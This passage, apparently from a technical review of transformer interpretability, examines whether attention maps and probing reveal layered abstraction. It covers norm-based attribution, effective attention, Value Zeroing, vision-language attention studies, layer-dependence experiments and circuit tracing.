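Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a full stop and 0.1 to "cat". If the transformed vector of the full stop has a length of 0.1 and that of "cat" has a length of 2, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.20. "Cat" therefore contributes more than twice as much as the full stop, even though the attention map shows the full stop with nine times the weight.

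Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. The marker that separates the paragraphs often received large weights, but its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary words. The correction therefore matters most for default targets, the same problem seen with sinks. It is smaller elsewhere, since vector lengths in an average head typically vary by about 22 percent around their mean.

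BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). So an attention map tends to exaggerate how much words like "the" contribute.

The measure also matched words more accurately in a German–English translation model. Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution, then compared the matches with a reference set. In the best layer, using contributions cut the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 percent. Earlier layers tended to attend to the German equivalent of the English word the model had just received, and later layers to the equivalent of the word it was about to produce. Sharp attention between two words can therefore mean different things at different depths.

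A vector's length doesn't capture its direction, so two tokens can contribute equally long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied a related problem, in which different attention weights produce exactly the same output. Suppose three tokens have transformed values of 0, 1 and 2. A head that puts all its attention on the second token outputs 1, and so does a head that splits its attention equally between the first and third. The attention entropy is 0 in the first case and 0.69 nats in the second, but later layers receive the same number.

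With real vectors, an alternative set of weights must leave every entry of the head's output unchanged and still sum to 1. If the value vectors have *d* entries and the text has *n* tokens, these are at most *d* + 1 conditions on *n* weights, so the weights can change in at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent ways without changing the output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens allows at least 63 such ways. Sharp attention leaves less room for these changes, because most of its weights are already close to zero and can't become negative.

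Some of the variation on an attention map may therefore have no effect, though the weights aren't meaningless, since the model does compute one particular set of them. Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that can't affect the output and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention to the separator in the middle layers. Effective attention can include negative numbers, so the usual entropy formula doesn't apply to it, and it can't simply replace the raw weights in a plot of sharpness against depth.

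### What a deep token contains

An attention map labels each column with an input word, but only the first layer attends to vectors that represent single words. Each layer adds information from other tokens, so a deep head that attends to "cat" receives a mix of information from "cat" and other tokens. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, a word's contribution to the vector at its own position shrinks steadily with depth, although it usually remains larger than any other word's.

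Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how far this separates attention from the input. Their 1,800 texts had at most 64 tokens each, short enough to avoid most of the ambiguity just described. They used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each head's output, then correlated these contributions with the attention weights. After four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads. In the last four layers, the median correlation was below 0.25.

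They also checked the method against the vectors that enter each head directly, where the correlation was above 0.85 for 90 percent of heads. This is a weaker test than it seems, because a head's output is a sum of weighted vectors, and its gradient with respect to one of them is roughly the attention weight times a fixed matrix. That formula almost guarantees close agreement within a head, but it doesn't determine how quickly agreement with the original words falls.

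Gradients are also limited because they measure how sensitive an output is to a vector but ignore the vector's size, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out. This may explain why researchers disagree about BERT's separator token. Pascual and colleagues conclude that the separator stores general context, which heads retrieve by attending to it, while Kobayashi and colleagues find that it contributes little. The gradient can be large even when the vector is small, so Kobayashi and colleagues' finding is better evidence of how much the separator contributes to the heads' output.

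If a deep head gives the position of "cat" a weight of 0.9, but only 30 percent of the vector there comes from the word itself, then through that position the word contributes roughly 27 percent of everything the head collects. The head attends sharply to one position, but its information comes from much of the sentence. This mismatch is worst in the late layers, whose attention maps people most often cite as evidence of refined concepts.

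Mixing is still compatible with a hierarchy, though. A position that has gathered context could plausibly hold an abstract property, such as being the cause of an event, and a head that attends sharply to that position might be retrieving that property. The attention map can't show this because it still labels the position "cat".

### Following information through the layers

One attempt to trace attention back to the input is attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema. It multiplies the attention maps of successive layers and assumes that half of each token's new vector comes from attention and half from the residual stream. If *A*ₗ is the map of layer *l* and *I* leaves every token where it is, then

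$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}$$

Suppose "ill" attends to "cat" with a weight of 0.8 in layer 2, and "cat" attends to "old" with a weight of 0.5 in layer 1. Rollout halves both weights, so the path from "old" through "cat" to "ill" has a weight of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Rollout adds up all such paths, so it can reveal indirect connections that no single layer's attention map contains.

But *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the equal split is unjustified. Rollout also ignores the size of the value vectors, so a sink with a tiny value vector still counts at its full attention weight. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a layer's parameters and can enlarge a small contribution or cancel a large one.

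*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes an alternative called Value Zeroing, which covers everything in one layer. To measure how much token *i* depends on token *j*, it sets the value vector of *j* to zero in every head and runs the rest of the layer as usual. Queries and keys stay the same, so the attention pattern doesn't change. The score is the cosine distance between the new output for token *i* and the original one:

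$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

In each test sentence, a single word determines which form of another word is correct. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT chose the right form 96 percent of the time, so it must have used the decisive word somewhere. Yet raw attention from the missing verb identified that word less well than random scores did. Accounting for the length of the value vectors helped considerably. When the analysis also included the residual stream and the rescaling step, but not the feed-forward block, BERT appeared not to use the word at all. Value Zeroing, which included the complete layer, picked out the word again.

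Accounting for more of the layer did not steadily improve the result, so a partial correction to an attention map may be worse than a simpler one. The test also has a weakness, because a method scores better if it finds the decisive word in every layer, though the model may need that word in only a few. Value Zeroing scores were high in the same layers where probes could best read the relevant grammatical information, which partly addresses this weakness.

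Value Zeroing still measures a token's effect only within a single layer. A large change in a token's vector may make no difference to the answer if later layers don't use it. The method also removes one token at a time, so if two words carry the same information, removing either may change little, making both look unimportant.

### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

*Seeing but Not Believing* compares attention with answers in models that take pictures and text. The questions are about documents, receipts, infographics and text in photographs, and human annotators had marked the region of each picture that contains the answer. The researchers measured attention in six models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

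They first divided the average attention per text token and per image token by the average over the whole input. Text tokens received more attention than image tokens at every depth, but the image's share grew in deeper layers. They then compared patches inside and outside the marked region. In the deeper layers, patches with the evidence received much more attention than the rest, whether or not the model answered correctly. Even when its attention was on the right place, the model sometimes declined to answer, gave only part of the answer or named something that wasn't in the picture.

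The study measured how well attention locates the evidence by calculating the probability that a patch inside the marked region receives more attention than a patch outside it. Chance is 50 percent. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability was 59.4 percent for the first half of the layers and 79.5 percent for the second half. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the two figures were much closer, at 73.1 and 76.9 percent.

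The layers that attend best to the evidence aren't always deep. In that LLaVA model they were layers 13 to 16 of 40, while in Qwen2.5-VL-32B they lay between 49 and 56 of 64. In Gemma 3, good layers recurred every few layers. Attention to the evidence is therefore common, but it doesn't develop steadily towards the output.

The researchers used this attention to help the models. They used 100 practice questions to select the best tenth of the layers, averaged those layers' attention to the picture, removed isolated bright spots and smoothed the result. Then they darkened the parts of the picture that received little attention and asked the question again. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

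| Model | Original picture | Instruction to focus on evidence | Gradient-based masking | Attention-based highlighting | Source of the attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5 | 38.8 | 46.4 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4 | 73.9 | 77.9 | 78.4 | Itself |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3 | 69.0 | 73.8 | 75.8 | Itself |
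| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 56.0 | 60.4 | 61.2 | Itself |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 75.3 | Itself |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

Highlighting improved all eight models, by 5.67 points on average. The largest gain, 11.1 points, was for LLaVA-NeXT, which used Qwen's attention because extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models exhausted the available memory. That gain therefore provides little evidence about whether a model fails to use what it attends to. The four models that used their own attention still all improved, by 4.6 to 6.5 points.

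The highlighted pictures also came with a different prompt, which limited the model to words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. This instruction alone could raise the score on a test that requires an exact match. The control prompt can't rule this out because it directed the model to focus on relevant evidence but didn't restrict its wording. Gradient-based masking, which locates relevant regions without relying on raw attention weights, achieved most of the same gain, so the benefit may come from showing any model where to look.

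The study shows that a model can attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. It offers two explanations, that models rely more on language habits than on the image and that they use context poorly in general, but tests neither. A simpler possibility is that too little information from the evidence reaches the rest of the model. If the image receives 10 percent of a head's attention and the evidence gets half of that, a map of attention within the image looks sharply focused even though the evidence receives only 5 percent of the head's attention.

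The study also doesn't establish that the models relied on this attention when they answered correctly. Testing that would require blocking attention to the marked region in the sharply focused layers and checking whether correct answers become wrong. Darkening the rest of the picture changes the input to every layer, so it can't isolate the contribution of those layers.

### Where attention changes and where importance lies

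Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared attention and influence more directly in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. If attention patterns show which layers a model relies on, the layers whose attention changes most during fine-tuning should matter most for the new task.

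They measured the change in each head's attention with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and grows as they differ. For importance, they used a method called edge attribution patching, which examines the connections between components such as heads and feed-forward blocks. It estimates how the result would change if a connection carried the signal from a damaged input, for instance a review with its emotional words masked. The importance of the connection from component *u* to component *v* is

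$$S_{u\to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v} L(x)\cdot \Delta a_{v,x}\big]\Big|$$

where Δ*a* is the change that the damaged signal makes to the input of *v*, and the gradient shows how strongly *L*, the lead of the right answer over its closest rival, responds to that input.

This is an approximation, so Li and colleagues checked it by actually replacing the signals. Replacing those on the 400 highest-ranked connections reduced performance by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random connections. The highest-ranked connections therefore matter more than random ones, but the large drop from replacing random ones shows that many others matter too.

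Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more widely. The layers with the largest changes were often not the most important ones. One likely reason is that attention can move between tokens that contribute almost nothing. For example, a head that shifts from one sink to another would show a large change with no effect on the answer. Another likely reason is that a layer's importance includes its feed-forward block, which attention patterns don't describe. Feed-forward blocks made up a larger share of the important components than of all components.

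The study measured changes in attention rather than its sharpness, and only in fairly small models. But its results are consistent with those of the masking experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which disabling the sharpest heads made little difference. In both cases, a conspicuous attention pattern was a poor guide to what the model depended on.

Researchers at Anthropic have worked on a different part of the problem, which is why a head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) starts from features, directions in the residual stream that correspond to recognisable properties. If the vector of the attending token is a sum of features *u*ₐ and that of the attended token is a sum of features *w*ᵦ, their matching score splits into a contribution from each pair:

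$$q_i\cdot k_j = \sum_a\sum_b u_a\,W_Q W_K^{\top}\,w_b^{\top}$$

A list of the largest pairs might show whether a head attends to "cat" because of the word's position in the sentence or because an earlier layer has marked it as the animal that "ill" describes. Finding out whether the model's answer depends on that attention still requires an intervention.

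## Do later layers build on abstractions found by earlier ones?

To test whether levels of abstraction appear in order, researchers train probes on each layer's vectors. They have found a rough order with many exceptions. To test whether later layers build on earlier ones, they disturb one layer and measure the effect on the others. They have found that some later layers do, mostly in the first half of the model, while the remaining layers largely refine a prediction.

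### The order of tasks in BERT

Older language software worked in stages. It labelled each word's part of speech, analysed the grammar, worked out who did what to whom and finally decided which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow this order. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes for eight tasks. For each task, the first probe could use only the word vectors that enter the model, the next could also use the output of layer 1, the next could use layers 1 and 2, and so on. If Δ*ₗ* is the improvement in the score when the probe gains access to layer *l*, the expected layer for the task is

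$$E = \frac{\sum_l l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}$$

If layer 1 raises the score by 20 points, layer 2 raises it by 10 and later layers add nothing, the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or about 1.3.

A 24-layer version of BERT handled parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and references to the same thing. A 12-layer version followed much the same order, handling each at roughly the same relative depth in the network.

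This order holds on average, but individual sentences often depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. After labelling it as the thing being "smoked", they changed the city label to an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues infer that BERT revises simple decisions based on more abstract ones. That is plausible, but one label changing after another doesn't show that the first change caused the second.

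The levels also overlap. Probes solved most examples within the first seven layers, perhaps by using shallow cues, while information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole network. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual model, but even part-of-speech information extended beyond the layers where it peaked.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the measurements for seven tasks but disputed the interpretation because of differences in context length, the number of tokens that a probe's label spans. In several of the tasks, labels that span more tokens tend to have a higher expected layer, and typical context length differs between tasks. Grammatical links had a lower expected layer than names of people, places and organisations at every context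 length. But if the test data contain only long links and short names, the links appear to come later.

This can happen, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the expected layer is 3 for short links, 6 for long links, 4 for short names and 7 for long names. If 90 percent of the links are long and 90 percent of the names are short, the averages are 5.7 for links and 4.3 for names, although links come before names at both lengths.

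Slobodkin and colleagues could put their seven tasks in 196 different orders by changing the mix of context lengths. That is far fewer than the 5,040 possible orders, so the kind of task still matters. But a published order may partly reflect how far apart the relevant words were.

### Items, relations and analogies in Llama

Bogdan looked for a similar order in Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model with 28 layers, using very short texts. The simplest, such as "An apple", named one object, and classifiers had to predict properties such as whether it is edible. Other texts paired two things, and the task was to predict whether the two belong together. The most difficult texts contained analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". In the hardest test, the false analogies reversed only the last pair, so each half still named two related things, and detecting the error required comparing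 the halves.

Single items were most readable in layers 2 to 7, relations between two items in layers 8 to 12, and four-item analogies in layers 10 to 15. On these texts, more abstract properties tend to peak in later layers, though the ranges for relations and analogies overlap.

The texts also get longer from one test to the next, which is the problem Slobodkin and colleagues identified. Another of Bogdan's experiments shows that distance alone can have this effect. He added about 100 words of unrelated filler after each text and trained the classifiers on the vector of the last filler word. The classifiers could still recover the same properties, but from deeper layers than before, even though the properties were no more abstract. Deep layers can therefore carry quite simple information about something the model read earlier.

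In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33, with a clear dip between. Bogdan speculates that there may be two hierarchies, one for nearby text and another for the wider context, or that the model returns to its first results and updates them with global information. Between layers 40 and 70, the information that attention added also alternated between more and less readable from one layer to the next, largely in the same layers across experiments. A steady increase in abstraction would not produce either pattern.

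### Boundaries and distances in an image model

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) probed a 12-layer vision transformer trained only to classify pictures. Sanghavi used one set of probes to detect whether a patch contained an object boundary, as marked by human annotators, and another to estimate each patch's depth (its distance from the camera) in photographs of rooms. Detecting boundaries depends mostly on neighbouring patches, while estimating depth depends on cues such as perspective and the relative size of furniture.

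The table gives the results for linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer. The boundary score is average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the patches and about 0.34 for a random one.

| Layer | Boundary score, trained model | Boundary score, random weights | Average distance error, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.127 m |
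| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 1.076 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 m |

Sanghavi's central finding is that probes recover boundaries best at layer 5 and distance best at layer 8. But the table lists the same distance error for both layers, so the later peak depends on a difference too small to appear there. A larger probe, a small neural network, recovered boundaries best at layers 6 and 7 and distance best at layer 6, so the gap between the two peaks disappears.

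The early layers show that boundaries become readable before distances, even though the peaks don't show this. By layer 3, the boundary score has completed 96 percent of its rise, but the distance error has completed only 20 percent of its fall.

The random-weight control supports the claim that training produced most of this information. The random model's boundary score stays near 0.60 from layer 3 onwards, well below the trained model's peak. Its score rises from 0.392 to 0.597 over the first three layers, although Sanghavi describes it as flat across all layers. Some of the early rise therefore comes from mixing the patches, even with random weights.

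A successful probe shows that a layer's vectors contain a property in a form the probe can extract, but the rest of the model may not use it. In the control, distance was partly readable in the random model too, probably because the lower part of an indoor photograph usually shows things closer to the camera and each patch's vector includes its position. A network with random weights hasn't learned to use this information.

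Sanghavi also removed the direction in the vectors that the distance probe reads. At layer 8 the probe's error rose by 83 percent, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Most of this follows from algebra. A linear probe computes *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the patch's vector, *w* holds the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. Removing the direction of *w* from *h* makes *w* · *h* zero, so the probe gives the answer *b* for every patch. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to *w*, so removing it changes little. As Sanghavi acknowledges, the test shows that the probe depends on the direction, not that the model uses distance to classify pictures. Showing that the model does so would require measuring how removing the direction affects its classifications.

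Sanghavi also replaced the distance component of one picture's vectors with that of another and used probes at later layers to measure the effect. After a change at layer 8, 76 percent of the effect remained one layer later and 18 percent at layer 12. After a change at layer 1, only 12 percent remained one layer later. Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly recomputes distance from the other information in the vectors. But each layer has its own probe, and if two probes read somewhat different directions, the second will detect less of the change even if the residual stream has carried it intact.

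One layer can also contain several levels of abstraction. Robinson, Conwell and Bonner (2024), in *Representational subspaces with different levels of abstraction in transformers*, sorted the dimensions of an image model's vectors into three groups and compared them with brain scans of a person looking at photographs. Within the same network, dimensions dominated by patch position resembled activity in early visual areas, while another group resembled activity in later visual areas slightly more than the other groups did. The evidence on abstraction comes from one model and one representative participant, but it is a reason not to assign each layer a single level.

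The probing studies support a tendency toward ordered levels, since properties that depend on one word or a small area usually become readable in earlier layers than those that depend on more of the input. It is less certain how much of this order reflects abstraction rather than the layers needed to combine distant information. The order also doesn't continue through the final layers. Boundaries and distances became harder to read in the last layer of the image model, and Bogdan's items and relations faded in the deep layers of the smaller Llama. Accuracy similarly declined after the middle layers in the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues probed.

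### Deleting and swapping layers

If each layer built on the one before it, changing the order of the layers should ruin the result. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested this in GPT-2 and Pythia models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbours, without retraining, and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that many neighbouring layers can work in either order.

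The first layer was an exception in every model, because removing it made the predictions almost random. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

From these results and others, they propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function |
|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins pieces of words into words and names |
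| Feature engineering | Builds up information about meaning and context |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns this information into candidate next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and adjusts the final prediction |

The name of the last stage could be confusing because it refers to the prediction, not to attention. In some Pythia models, even the prediction becomes less certain in the final layers. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and say that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can occur at once. In their account, features become more abstract during the second stage, but the model then has to convert them back into a particular token, so the last layers are not the most abstract.

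Robustness to swapping layers makes a strict chain of layers less likely, but it can't rule out composition. A later layer might depend on something computed five layers earlier, and several layers might do the same job, so that the model would still work without any one of them.

### Which layers depend on which

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured this dependence more directly. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems, then ran it again with one layer skipped, and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed. They chose mathematics because it should require combining intermediate results and because earlier studies had found it especially sensitive to missing layers.

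If *h*ₗ is the residual stream as it enters layer *l*, that layer contributes *h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ. With a bar marking the run in which the earlier layer is missing, the change in the contribution is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that layer *l*'s contribution is unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original contribution. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all tokens and problems so that a dependence that appears only occasionally would still count.

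Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed the layers after it much less, but affected the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore contribute to the predictions largely independently of one another.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. If late layers produced abstract results for general use, later tokens should be able to use them through attention, but in this model they hardly did.

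At about the same point, near the middle, the layers' contributions dropped sharply relative to the residual stream, and those from attention dropped the most. The contributions also changed direction, as much of the first half tended to remove what was already in the stream, while the second half tended to reinforce it.

Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions began to approach the final one near the middle of the model. The layers in the second half seem mainly to adjust the probabilities of the next token.

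Ten problems are a small sample, although the same team reports supporting results for other Llama and Qwen models. A larger concern is that skipping one layer at a time can miss work that several layers duplicate. If layers 50 and 55 compute the same thing and layer 60 uses it, skipping either one may change little. The experiment would then underestimate how much later layers build on earlier ones.

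A more local version of the test did show clear dependence between some layers. The researchers subtracted one layer's contribution from a later layer's input without letting the change spread through the layers between. The later layer responded strongly in a few pairs and hardly at all in most others. Some of the strongly dependent pairs were far apart, and some linked different tokens, as induction heads do.

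### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solves a problem by composition, a problem with more steps should need more layers, because each step has to wait for the last. Csordás and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics with five levels of difficulty and on questions that require linking several facts, with 20 examples at each level. For each set they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens:

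$$d = \sum_l l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here *e*ₗ is the influence of layer *l*. The score rises if the model relies more on its later layers. It did not rise with harder mathematics or with more facts to link.

They also followed individual prompts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers and operations mattered until about the middle of the model, and none did after that. If the model had calculated step by step, it should have used the first numbers early and the last ones later. For a question that required two facts, the pattern was less clear, but the second half of the model still showed no sign of useful computation.

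Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models process problems with a fixed circuit and don't break them into parts. The depth score can't establish this for every problem, because it measures only influence on later tokens and would miss steps that take place one after another at a single token. A model can also write out its intermediate results, and then no single token requires a long internal calculation.

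The same team compared two Qwen 2.5 models, a shallower one with 1.5 billion parameters and a deeper one with 14 billion. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the deeper model's vectors from the shallower model's. If the extra layers computed something new, some of the deeper model's layers should have had no good match. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. Tenney and colleagues had seen the same pattern in BERT. This suggests that the deeper model spreads a similar computation over more layers. But even the best match can be imperfect, and whatever the map fails to predict could include new abstractions.

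The limit seems to come from how models are trained rather than from the transformer design itself. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and stronger still when training didn't require the model to predict the wording of the question. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly failed to produce the effect.

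### Circuits that compose

The best evidence that later layers build on earlier abstractions comes from individual cases. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, could come from an intermediate step (Dallas is in Texas) or from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

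A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the researchers' method in detail. The method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a large set of features, many of which respond to recognisable things such as Texas or the instruction to name a capital. For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each one drives the others. The graph describes the replacement model and only suggests how the original works, so they test it by changing the same features in the original.

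The graph contained both the shortcut and the longer route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, while those for naming a capital barely changed. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model must therefore have used the intermediate result, which a probe for "Texas" could not have established.

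Texas is hardly more abstract than Dallas, so this example shows a chain of steps more clearly than a hierarchy of abstractions. A second example, in which the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, comes closer to a hierarchy. In the French prompt, the model first assembled the word "contraire" from its pieces, then activated features for opposites that also respond in other languages. These combined with features for smallness to produce a general notion of largeness, which the model then expressed in French. When the researchers replaced the smallness features with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages.

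Some of the interventions were strong. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers set the new features to six times their normal strength, and the answer changed at about four times. This shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at normal strength.

Here too, abstraction rises and then falls. When the team compared translations of the same paragraphs, the features in the middle layers overlapped most between languages, while those at the beginning and end were specific to one language. This agrees with the stages Lad and colleagues propose.

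Composition can start very early. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) transferred internal signals between matched inputs to trace how Llama2-7B joins the pieces of an English word, and found that this happens in layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, sometimes through several intermediate tokens, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece. This is a small example of a later component building on an earlier one, but both are in the same layer, so a plot of attention across layers wouldn't show it.

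Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, which they call existence proofs. Their method copies the original attention patterns without explaining them. In the French example, the features for opposites acted partly by changing where heads attend, which the graph could not show. The feature-pair method of *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described earlier, adds such effects to the graphs.

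### How both results can hold

The findings of Csordás and colleagues and the attribution graphs can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because the two teams measured different things. A circuit that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin needs only a few layers that depend on one another. It can fit within the first half of a model and leave the average dependence between late layers low. One would expect such circuits to produce the few strongly linked pairs that Csordás and colleagues found.

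The lack of extra depth for harder problems is more difficult to reconcile with general step-by-step reasoning. If a model could chain any number of facts internally, a question with four links should use more layers than one with two. As the shortcut in the Dallas example suggests, this may be because the model has learned separate circuits and associations for common combinations, which work in parallel. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 this way, with one pathway estimating the total while another works out the last digit. Combining the two results is composition, but part of the calculation happens in parallel rather than in successive steps.

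In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found a similar division by changing inputs and outputs separately. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "Four months from January is". One intervention shifted the vector for "January" towards that of another month. The other shifted the vector of the last token, from which the model predicts its answer, towards the vectors that precede a different answer.

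Changing the input month was effective in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the last token was effective in the final third. Calculations with weekdays and clock times showed the same two phases. By the transition, the relevant information from the month has apparently reached the last token, so changing the month in later layers is no longer effective. This transition is deeper than the midpoint that Csordás and colleagues found, which isn't surprising because the models and measures differ.

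These two phases show that the model processes the context before it settles on an answer, but not how many steps the processing takes. A single lookup from "four" and "January" to "May" would produce the same curves. Haim and McNamee also found structured, readable information at every depth, but its effect on the answer depended on the layer, so this is another case where the model may not use information that a probe can read.

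### Models that hardly need their depth

Transformers for tables provide a useful contrast. They receive labelled rows as examples and predict the missing label of a new row, such as whether a patient has diabetes. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) studied eight such models on 171 classification datasets. They removed a run of consecutive layers and put a single affine map in its place:

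$$H_{\text{after}} \approx H_{\text{before}}\,W + b$$

*H* contains the tokens' vectors, and the researchers fitted *W* and *b* to the model's own vectors without using the labels of the rows to be predicted. An affine map can multiply, add and shift, but it can't make one step depend on the result of another the way several non-linear layers can. If the composed steps are linear, though, they can be combined into a single such map. In the toy transformer described earlier, the full expression equals *x*(*I* + *W*₁)(*I* + *W*₂), which is one matrix applied to *x*.

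Replacing half the layers lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.002 in every model. AUROC measures ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the models lost no more than 0.007 when only one layer remained. The missing layers had still contributed, because most models fell to chance when the researchers kept one layer and left out the map.

The losses were larger on tasks where composition should matter. With only one layer left, six of the models lost an average of 0.128 on a dataset whose labels follow a logical rule involving several columns. Models that predict a number instead of a class also needed about half their layers to stay accurate.

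However, Cannistraci and Vogt fitted the map separately for each dataset. In a small test model, a map fitted on other tasks worked much worse. So even if the result for any one dataset is nearly linear, the original layers may adapt their computation to each dataset, which a fixed map can't do.

These models also provide the best case for reading a hierarchy from attention. Their attention stayed close to uniform, averaging 81 to 95 percent of its maximum entropy, while the language model Qwen3-4B had sharp and highly variable attention. The models with little sharpening also had little need for depth, as the claim predicts. But the two kinds of model differ in their data, training and purpose, so the comparison can't show that sharpening and the need for depth go together in general.

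In language models, the evidence is against a hierarchy that spans all the layers. Experiments that change an intermediate result have confirmed that later layers use the results of earlier ones in some circuits, but most of the known dependence between layers is in the first half of the model. When attention sharpens near the end, as it does in Qwen3-1.7B, it does so where researchers have found the least evidence that layers build on one another.

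## When do attention maps match a known hierarchy?

Nobody knows the true hierarchy behind ordinary text or photographs, so researchers can't check an attention map against it. Several teams have instead designed their own hierarchy, generated data from it, and trained small transformers on that data. The attention maps of these models sometimes match the designed hierarchy closely, which is the best evidence that a hierarchy can be read from attention. However, the match is in which tokens attend to which, and the sharpness of the attention is a much poorer guide to the hierarchy.

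### A tree with sixteen leaves

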